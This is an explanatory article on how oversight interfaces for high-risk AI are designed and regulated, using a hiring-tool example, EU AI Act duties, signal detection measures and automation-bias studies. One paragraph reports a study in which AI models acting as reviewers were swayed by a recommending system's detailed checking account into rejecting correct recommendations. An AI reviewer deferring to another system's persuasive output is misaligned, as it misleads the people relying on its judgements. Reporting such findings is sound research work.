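# Human oversight interfaces for high-risk AI: how they are designed and what law can require of them

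## What is an oversight interface, and who decides how it is built?

An oversight interface is the set of screens, alerts and controls a person uses to monitor an AI system and correct it when it goes wrong. Employers, banks, hospitals and police forces use AI systems to sort job applications, score borrowers, read scans and match faces. Because these systems can make mistakes, lawmakers have often required a person to supervise them. How much that person can notice and change depends on the information and controls the interface provides, and on the time and authority their organisation gives them.

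A hypothetical employer has 300 applications for one post and has bought a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100 for fit with the job. A recruiter reviews the applications and decides whom to interview. An accountant who trained abroad has a score of 31 because the tool did not recognise her diploma. The score is wrong, and only the recruiter could notice before the rejection goes out.

On Screen A, the recruiter first sees a large red score of 31 and the recommendation "do not invite". One click accepts the recommendation and brings up the next applicant. To read the application, she has to click a link. To override the tool, which means replacing its output with her own decision, she has to write down a reason.

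Screen B shows the application first. The recruiter reads it and records whether she would invite or reject the applicant. The score appears only after that. If it differs from her view, she looks again and decides.

The same model makes the same mistake on both screens. To catch it on Screen A, the recruiter has to open a file that nothing has prompted her to open, disagree with a score she has already seen, and then write a justification. On Screen B, she has read about the diploma by the time the 31 appears, so the gap between her view and the score is a warning. Screen B also stores her first view next to the score, so the employer can count how often they differ. On Screen A, a click on "accept" leaves the same record whether she studied the application for five minutes or never opened it.

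Screen A may encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. But its written reason discourages arbitrary overrides and gives an auditor something to read. Screen B takes extra time on all 300 applications, including the many where the tool is right, and the recruiter's own first view may be careless or prejudiced. Experiments are needed to find out which design catches more errors.

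### The overseer and the two organisations behind her

The recruiter is the overseer, the person assigned to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene when its output is wrong or harmful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight is a deliberate activity. Somebody has to give a named person the role, train them for it and fit it into the organisation. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a demanding test, because a recruiter can review every file without reducing the number of wrong rejections.

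The framework also separates three levels of ambition. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, the human spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy is harder still, because the human must correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones unchanged well enough that the pair outperforms either one alone. The recruiter's task is mainly error detection, although an employer that buys such a tool probably hopes for synergy.

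In EU law, the software company is the provider and her employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, outside purely personal use. An employer that commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name is both.

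The ranking tool is also a high-risk AI system, meaning one that the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, subjects to its strictest duties short of a ban because of the product it belongs to or the field it is used in. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes almost exactly this case, in which a tool scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to review and override its recommendations. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, since it has no influence on who gets one. The duties for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

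Researchers who study oversight mostly treat the screen as one part of sociotechnical design, which means designing the technology, the person's task and the organisation around them as one system. Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for oversight into human factors (knowledge, skill, motivation), technical factors (the model's reliability, the displays, the warnings) and organisational factors (time, resources, clear responsibilities). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, describes the interface as a crucial part of those conditions. It is less clear how much a better screen can make up for problems with the other conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examined which features of oversight work interface design can and cannot address, through a three-month study in which tutors oversaw an AI system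 and later switched to a modified interface.

### In the loop, on the loop, and before or after use

People can check an AI system at several points in its life, and only some of that checking happens through an oversight interface. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes design time, run time and inspection time. In the hiring example, the provider's engineers work at design time when they test whether the tool recognises foreign diplomas before they sell it. The recruiter works at run time, and an auditor who compares rejection rates in last quarter's logs works at inspection time. Lauber-Rönsberg points out that human oversight has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in everyday use, because it has to take place while the system is in use.

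The recruiter sees only one application at a time while the tool is running. If it marks down everyone with a foreign diploma by ten points, she can't tell from any single file, and the pattern emerges only when somebody looks at the scores together. Gaube and colleagues deal with this by splitting oversight into layers, which they illustrate with a hypothetical tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager, the real-time layer, gets a tool that warns of poor sound and transcription errors, and can ignore an individual's score. A technician, the systemic layer, watches a dashboard of fairness measures across groups and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers assess whether the problems that the others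 report amount to unfair treatment.

With layered oversight, two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The team found this risk in the hiring case when they wrote down who was responsible for what.

Oversight at run time is usually divided into having a human "in the loop" and having a human "on the loop", though writers use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can step in to stop or change it.

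With both Screen A and Screen B, the recruiter is in the loop, because nobody receives an invitation or a rejection until she clicks. Suppose the employer changes one setting, so that the tool rejects everyone below 40 after 48 hours unless she objects. She can still stop the accountant's rejection, but if she is ill, busy or distracted, it now goes out instead of waiting for her. Baum and Laux note that this counts as one step up on a well-known scale of automation levels, although the human's role has changed in kind. The step is from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where the human has limited time for a veto.

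The answer also depends on the process in question. Suppose the tool sorts the 300 applications by score and the recruiter stops reading once she has filled her interview slots. She is then in the loop for choosing whom to invite, but at best on the loop for choosing whose application gets read. An accountant with a score of 31 is near the bottom of the list, so the recruiter may never reach the screen where she could have corrected the error.

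Baum and Laux argue that putting a person in the loop is often not a stronger safeguard than putting one on the loop. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging it, is technically in the loop but provides no oversight. Such arrangements seem to be common. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes oversight in many deployed systems as a single review step or a nominal approval screen, with little view of what the system is doing and little power to intervene. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight proper happens on the loop, and is the job of someone with the preparation and the means to step in. The AI Act doesn't strictly follow that line. It requires people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, where the deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent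 people have separately confirmed it.

The distinction matters for the recruiter because she holds both roles: she makes the hiring decision with the tool's help, and she is also supposed to scrutinise the tool. Baum and Laux accept that the person already in the loop is sometimes the only plausible overseer. They suggest putting an independent overseer at a higher layer, or designing the system to reveal when the person's judgement disagrees with independent benchmarks. Screen B does a modest version of the second by recording her view before the score can influence it. Screen A has no comparable feature, although her causal role is the same on both screens.

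### Who makes which choice

The provider chose almost everything that separates Screen A from Screen B before the recruiter logged in, including the order of information, the size and colour of the number, the default action and the text box. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system with suitable interface tools, and must either build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, here the employer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and support them, but remains free to organise its own resources.

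| Choice | Who usually makes it | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen shows, and in what order | Provider | Score first or application first |
| Which controls exist and which action is easiest | Provider | One click to accept, a written reason to override |
| How many cases each person handles, and how fast | Deployer | 300 applications in a day |
| Who oversees, with what training and authority | Deployer | Whether the recruiter may invite a low scorer without asking her manager |
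| How closely to look, and whether to object | Overseer | Opening the application behind the link |

How much a customer can change the interface varies. Some products let the customer's administrator switch a text box on or off, and a large employer can negotiate changes that a small one can't.

The split matters because either organisation can undo the other's work. Suppose the provider supplies Screen B, but the employer gives the recruiter one seven-hour day for all 300 applications. She then has 84 seconds per application to read the file, record a view, compare it with the score and decide. She will probably start entering whatever view gets her to the score fastest, which would make Screen B work like Screen A, only slower. Conversely, a recruiter with ten minutes per file and a manager who welcomes objections might do quite well on Screen A.

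The overseer normally doesn't design the interface or set her own workload. She controls her own attention and her willingness to object, and both wear down under conditions that other people choose. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* lists among the known failures of the role that overseers can be held responsible for outcomes they had no effective way to influence.

### Four kinds of legal rule

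A legislator who wants the accountant to get a fair reading can regulate in four ways.

One way to regulate an oversight interface is to prescribe a design feature. For example, a law could require every applicant-ranking tool to show the application before the score. An inspector can check that quickly, and the provider knows exactly what to build. But a feature suited to one setting may mean little in another. Article 14 mentions a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. That makes obvious sense for a machine with moving parts but is harder to interpret for hiring. Langer and colleagues report that a Dagstuhl seminar working group on job-matching platforms listed the meaning of a "safe state" among its open problems.

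A law can instead prescribe a result and leave the means to the provider and the deployer. It might require recruiters to catch nine in ten of the tool's wrong scores in a test. Article 14 does this without setting a number when it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A rule about results allows designs that no legislator has thought of, but somebody has to decide what result is good enough and then measure it.

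Rules about process require an organisation to take certain steps and document them, regardless of the result. An employer might have to test the screen with its own recruiters before using it and record the problems they find. The AI Act, for example, requires providers to run a quality management system and certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. These steps are easy to verify on paper, but a company can complete all of them and still ship Screen A.

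Liability applies after the harm. If the accountant finds out why she was denied the interview, she can sue for discrimination, and a court can order the employer to pay damages. Liability doesn't dictate which oversight interface the employer buys, but it gives the employer a reason to choose carefully. Its weakness is that rejected applicants seldom learn that they were scored, let alone that the score was wrong.

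These rules also bind different parties. A law that fixes the order of information on the screen binds the provider but does not change the 84 seconds, while a staffing rule binds the employer but does not change the screen. A rule that requires a certain result, or imposes liability for the harm, can cover both the screen and the workload, but then a regulator or a court has to work out whether the accountant lost her interview because of the provider's design or the employer's timetable.

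## What must an overseer be able to see and do?

The recruiter can rescue the accountant's application only if she can tell that the score of 31 is wrong, has the power to change the outcome, is alert enough to use it, and wants to. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer does this effectively if and only if she meets the same four conditions, which they call epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

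### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much of it an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button or manual controls. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. The interface can provide override buttons, undo functions and manual modes, but the employer also has to make sure that using them has an effect. Otherwise the overseer has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that is broken or a chance to give input that the workplace ignores by default. A recruiter's override is also a pseudo-option if her manager routinely restores the tool's ranking after she changes it.

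Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some of this, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. In the accountant's case, the screen has to show the diploma, the recruiter has to know from her own expertise what it is worth, and it would help if the provider had warned her that the tool handles foreign diplomas badly. Gaube and colleagues break the problem down by asking whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Screen B makes the diploma easier to detect, but the recruiter can still misjudge it if she doesn't know the foreign qualification.

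Explanations of the output and a clear display of the input can both improve epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that the list of oversight abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act includes correctly interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which is the source of the accountant's problem. They also suggest software that preselects cases for review, for example by setting aside applicants whom the tool has obviously scored fairly. That would give the recruiter more time for the rest, but she would never see any mistakes in the cases that the filter's builder chose to exclude.

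Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Severe lack of sleep or a dull job can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Self-control in their sense doesn't require slow deliberation, and someone who hits the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures a colleague still has it. Since boredom and exhaustion come largely from the work itself, the deployer can do much to support self-control by designing a job with varied tasks, some autonomy, feedback and tolerable demands. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found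 this ineffective and frustrating.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. In an extreme case, a racist who oversees university admissions has causal power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary failure comes from conflicting roles. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, she can't fully do both.

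Requiring a written reason, as Screen A does, could affect the recruiter's intentions for better or worse. Having to justify herself may make her look more carefully, but Sterz and colleagues also expect some overseers to leave a wrong output alone if they know that overriding it means filing a report and fear they have no good explanation to give. A law can require a text box more easily than it can require motivation. Of the four conditions, fitting intentions has the weakest counterpart in the AI Act, because the Act regulates what people do and doesn't address their motives except through the threat of fines.

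The conditions for effective oversight overlap with those for moral responsibility. On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and she is an effective overseer if she also has fitting intentions. A recruiter who lacks the authority to change a score is therefore neither an effective overseer nor to blame. People seem to feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility doesn't have to depend on the same conditions.

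### How much oversight is enough?

The 2025 Dagstuhl seminar kept the four conditions but treated them as factors that influence whether oversight is effective. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently reducing risks. Oversight is effective only when those risks have in fact become sufficiently small. Under this definition, training, interface design and organisational support aren't oversight either, although oversight can't work without them.

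An overseer could meet the 2024 definition, which describes a person, without meeting the Dagstuhl definition, which describes a result. Suppose the recruiter has authority, good information, a sensible workload and fair intentions, but wrong rejections still go out at the old rate. By the Dagstuhl definition, her oversight isn't effective. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that her epistemic access can't have been sufficient, but then we need to look at the results to find out whether she met their conditions.

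Both definitions also rely on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different levels of control. The seminar's working group on law concluded that legal criteria alone can't settle the threshold and that somebody has to make a value judgement. This seems right to me in principle, but it gives an inspector little guidance.

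At a minimum, decisions should contain fewer errors with the overseer than without her. Checking this requires counting both the errors she corrects and those she introduces.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here, the signal is an error by the AI system. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Judging an overseer takes both rates, since a recruiter who overrides every recommendation has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

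The theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong scores look plausible and some correct ones look odd. The overseer overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct outputs arouse:

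d' = z(H) - z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly -1. An overseer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often therefore has a d' of zero, and is no better than a coin. The same two rates also give the position of the threshold, in a formula that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

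c = -0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

A high c means that the overseer wants strong evidence before she overrides, and a low or negative c means that she overrides readily.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer who rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones has a d' of about 1.5.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
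| AI output is wrong | 30 errors corrected | 20 errors remain | 50 |
| AI output is correct | 95 errors created | 855 correct results remain | 950 |

She corrects 30 errors and creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115, even though she is much better than chance at spotting errors. Only about a quarter of her overrides are right. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

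The trouble is that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the overseer corrects a share pH of all cases and spoils a share (1-p)F. She reduces the number of errors only if

pH > (1-p)F

With p = 0.05 and H = 0.60, F has to stay below about 3.2%. Even an overseer who caught every error would need a false alarm rate below about 5.3%. The rule also becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, an overseer with a 60% hit rate would have to keep her false alarm rate below about 0.6%. If the system were wrong more than one time in seven, the original overseer would be a net benefit despite her false alarms.

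Reviewing fewer cases can therefore result in fewer errors. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors concern a group of 100 applicants with foreign diplomas, and the overseer reviews only that group, with the same hit and false alarm rates. She corrects 18 errors and creates 7, which leaves 39. This works only if somebody knows where the errors cluster, and nobody reviews the 20 errors outside the group.

### Why suspicion alone doesn't help

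An employer worried about missed errors might add a banner to the screen reading "This tool makes mistakes. Be critical." The banner doesn't show which scores are wrong, so it makes the recruiter more suspicious of the accountant's 31 but also of every correct score. In signal detection terms, it lowers her threshold for judging a score wrong but doesn't change d', her ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones.

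Keeping d' fixed at its value in the example and moving only the threshold gives these results for the same 1,000 cases:

| Threshold | H | F | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides readily | 80% | 24% | 40 | 232 | 242 |
| Original overseer | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Overrides reluctantly | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Best possible threshold | 13% | 0.4% | 6 | 3 | 47 |

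An employer who reported only the hit rate could present the top row as a success, since the overseer now catches 80% of errors instead of 60%. The bottom row is perhaps more discouraging, because at this level of sensitivity an overseer does best by almost never overriding, which removes about three errors out of 50.

Better sensitivity reduces errors much more. If the overseer still caught 60% of the errors but wrongly rejected only 2% of the correct outputs, d' would be about 2.3 and 39 errors would remain. To reach that sensitivity, she needs information that separates wrong outputs from correct ones. For example, a note saying that the tool could not read the "education" field, shown only on the files where this happened, would make her more suspicious of the accountant's score but not of the others.

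Experiments on displays support the claim that a threshold can move without a change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a particular theme. People needed less evidence to say yes when the design gave an AI recommendation than when they had no AI, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between designs. Because the task was to spot themes, the study didn't measure how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but similar thresholds, which suggests that hiring experts wouldn't solve the threshold problem.

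*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift when the overseers were AI models. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations and could always see the evidence against each wrong one. The researchers varied the level of detail in an account of checking that appeared to come from the recommending system. Hit rates stayed above 99%, but as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described cut false alarms sharply but did not eliminate them. These results may not carry over to people, but they show that a near-perfect hit rate can be weak evidence of an overseer's reliability.

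The same caution applies to warnings. In a simulated medical task, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*) found that emphasising the AI's risk of error made people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions. This higher hit rate could reflect either better sensitivity or a lower threshold for rejecting suggestions, and telling which requires knowing how often people rejected correct ones. In another of their experiments, a warning gave some protection, but people who received AI help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

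### What the calculation assumes

The 1,000-case example assumes that every override reverses the output, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right result and rejecting a correct one always produces a wrong result. This fits a choice between "invite" and "reject". It fits less well if the recruiter can send a doubtful file to a colleague, because her 95 false alarms would then require 95 extra readings but might cause few or no wrong decisions. When the output is a drug dose or a credit limit, the assumption can overstate how many errors the overseer corrects, because the overseer may recognise that a number is wrong and replace it with another wrong number.

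It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In the example the overseer creates 95 errors to correct 30, so she does more good than harm if leaving a wrong output in place is, on average, more than about 3.2 times as harmful as overturning a correct one. That could easily be true of a tool that detects bleeding in brain scans, where a missed bleed may kill the patient and a false alarm may mean another look at the scan. It could also be untrue if the false alarm leads to unnecessary surgery. In hiring, the employer may care most about interviewing unsuitable people, while the accountant cares about being wrongly turned away, and no formula can determine whose assessment of the harm to use.

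### When nobody agrees on the right answer

To calculate H and F, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. This is easy with the accountant, because the tool failed to recognise a valid diploma, but other cases are harder. Suppose a second applicant scores ten points lower because four years caring for a child left her with less work experience. If fairness means that equal experience earns an equal score, the output is correct and overriding it is a false alarm. But if fairness means that applicants shouldn't lose out for having cared for a child, the output is wrong and the override is a hit. The recruiter's measured performance therefore depends on which standard the assessor picks, even if she notices and does the same things.

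In their signal detection paper, Langer and colleagues argue that the theory can still handle unfairness if somebody first chooses a standard for it. An employer or regulator therefore has to choose the standard before measuring, and people who disagree with it will have reason to reject the results. It would also help the recruiter to know the standard. Otherwise, she and her colleagues may apply different ideas of fairness to the same applications, and this disagreement may partly explain what looks like poor sensitivity.

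Choosing a standard doesn't help with patterns that show up only across many files, because there may be no single file in which the recruiter could have scored a hit. Even where a single right answer exists, it can be hard to obtain. For example, an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) explains that reliable answers for judging human decisions are scarce, and that in healthcare they often require a panel of experts, which is so expensive that only select clinical studies use one.

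An employer can get around part of this by having several experts judge a sample of files independently and calculating H and F only where they agree. The figures then cover only the clear cases, and the recruiter may do much worse on the contested ones. Such tests also cost far more than ticking off a list of interface features. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum identify this trade-off as a central difficulty in checking whether organisations comply with the law.

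## Which screen designs help people catch the AI's errors?

Experimenters usually deal with the lack of a known right answer by planting the AI system's errors themselves. Radiology suits this method because a biopsy or a later scan can show whether a patient had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system's suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

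When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

The fall from 80% to 20% doesn't cleanly measure automation bias. The researchers had no comparison with unaided reading, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included that comparison. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with sham AI results. Four of the X-rays showed cancer but later carried a false "normal" label. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without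 AI and between 21% and 33% with the false label, depending on how the researchers presented it. Wrong AI results therefore do cause errors, and the way they are presented seems to affect how many.

One explanation is that people look less hard for other evidence once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease medicine, traces this idea to aviation research. Eye tracking gives it some support. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham recorded the gaze of 10 mammogram readers. When a commercial AI tool had missed a cancer, the readers fixed their eyes on the image slightly less often than without AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), but the share of these cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39%. The change in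 gaze is probably too small to explain the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

Trust in the AI also affects whether people accept its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they had changed the category, they said they had trusted the AI over their own judgement about as often as they said it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they had changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. Prejudice can also affect which outputs people trust. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen on predictions of reoffending, people followed the algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk.

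### Judging before the AI's answer appears

On Screen B, the recruiter records her own view before she sees the score. This should stop the score from acting as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image, while the other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

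When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of diagnoses agreed with it in the group that saw the AI's results immediately, compared with 65% in the group that judged first. For the findings on which experts agree most, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with immediate AI results and 90% with delayed ones. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much that a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

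The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI afterwards. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those where the AI disagreed. They also rated the AI less useful and were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. This is a problem for Screen B, which relies on the recruiter taking a second look when the score differs from her view.

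In another experiment, people changed their minds too easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave 150 members of the public three criminal cases with witness statements and an AI assessment of the defendant's guilt. In the third case, the assessment was wrong and contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify it, and only 43% ended up with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

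When the AI was right, people who judged first were less accurate. Only 35% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment got both of those cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and less ambiguous witness statements, a wrong assessment again distorted judgements made after it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave innocent-looking defendants an average guilt rating of 28 if they had seen the wrong assessment and 18 if they hadn't.

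The radiologists were experts with a median of nine years' experience, which may be why they held on to their first views and the members of the public didn't. But in both experiments, the person who made the first judgement also had to weigh it against the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

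However, the independent procedure was worse at catching the AI's errors. Out of 100 cases, the first person disagreed with a correct AI answer in about 21 and with a wrong one in about 13. In the 21 cases where the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to the correct answer in roughly 7, while the tiebreaker got about 15 right. In the 13 where it was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer in 10, but the tiebreaker got only 6 right. The independent procedure still produced more correct decisions in total, but on these figures it would do more harm than ordinary advice if letting an AI error through were nearly twice as harmful as rejecting a correct AI answer.

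The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For the employer with 300 applications, that would mean 66 to 147 extra readings.

### Defaults and the effort of an override

Screen A lets the recruiter accept a score with one click but requires her to write a reason before overriding it. Agudo and colleagues used a milder version, with one button to confirm the AI's assessment and another to open a list of alternatives. They modelled it on RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials there disagreed with the system 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

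These two figures measure different things, so together they are less damning than they look. The 18% covers only the high-risk ratings, while the 3.2% covers all ratings. If most ratings are low and most low ratings are right, officials should often agree with them. The figures also can't show how much the buttons contributed, and neither can the experiments, because both groups had the same buttons.

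A default can work even without a button. Fogliato and colleagues preset every answer to "no", which saved time because only about 7% of the findings were present. But a radiologist who skipped a finding also recorded it as absent. The default was again the same in both groups, so the study could not measure its effect. People probably override less when overriding takes more work, but measuring how much less would take a study that changes only the number of clicks.

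### Confidence scores

A confidence score shows the overseer how likely the AI's answer is to be right, so she can focus on the doubtful cases. Dratsch suggested this, among other remedies, to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) after the mammography experiment.

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) used such a display in a study of torn knee ligaments. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. This crossover is a major strength of the design because it compares the same clinician's answers to the same scan. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, a confidence level and a colour that indicated how reliable the diagnosis was. Before the clinicians started, the researchers showed them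 examples of AI mistakes and warned them not to rely on low-confidence answers.

AI help raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average time per scan from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. The published breakdown of all 8,000 AI-assisted diagnoses also makes it possible to calculate how well the clinicians oversaw the AI:

| Share of all diagnoses | Clinician's final answer right | Clinician's final answer wrong |
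|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| AI wrong | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The clinicians caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of its correct answers, so they were more accurate with the AI than without it, and more accurate than the AI alone (90.9%). Outperforming both is unusual. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

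Even so, the AI misled the clinicians 132 times, meaning that they gave the right answer without AI but copied the AI's wrong answer with it. These cases made up 45.5% of their remaining mistakes. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were the most susceptible. Clinicians copied many of the wrong answers even though the screen showed a confidence of only 25%, along with the colour and the warning. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and none thought that the AI had misled them. Every AI-assisted scan came with a confidence score, so we can't tell from the study how many errors the scores prevented.

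### Explanations

An explanation could help people catch a wrong answer by showing the faulty reason behind it. If the hiring tool displayed "no degree found" as its reason, the recruiter would know at once that it had misread the accountant's diploma. But Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

More recent work mostly confirms this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement didn't indicate accuracy. People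 who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

In the same experiment, written explanations did make decisions more accurate, because they, too, led people to follow the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. People got no better at telling good advice from bad. An overseer who accepts everything from a system that is 75% accurate will be right 75% of the time without catching any errors.

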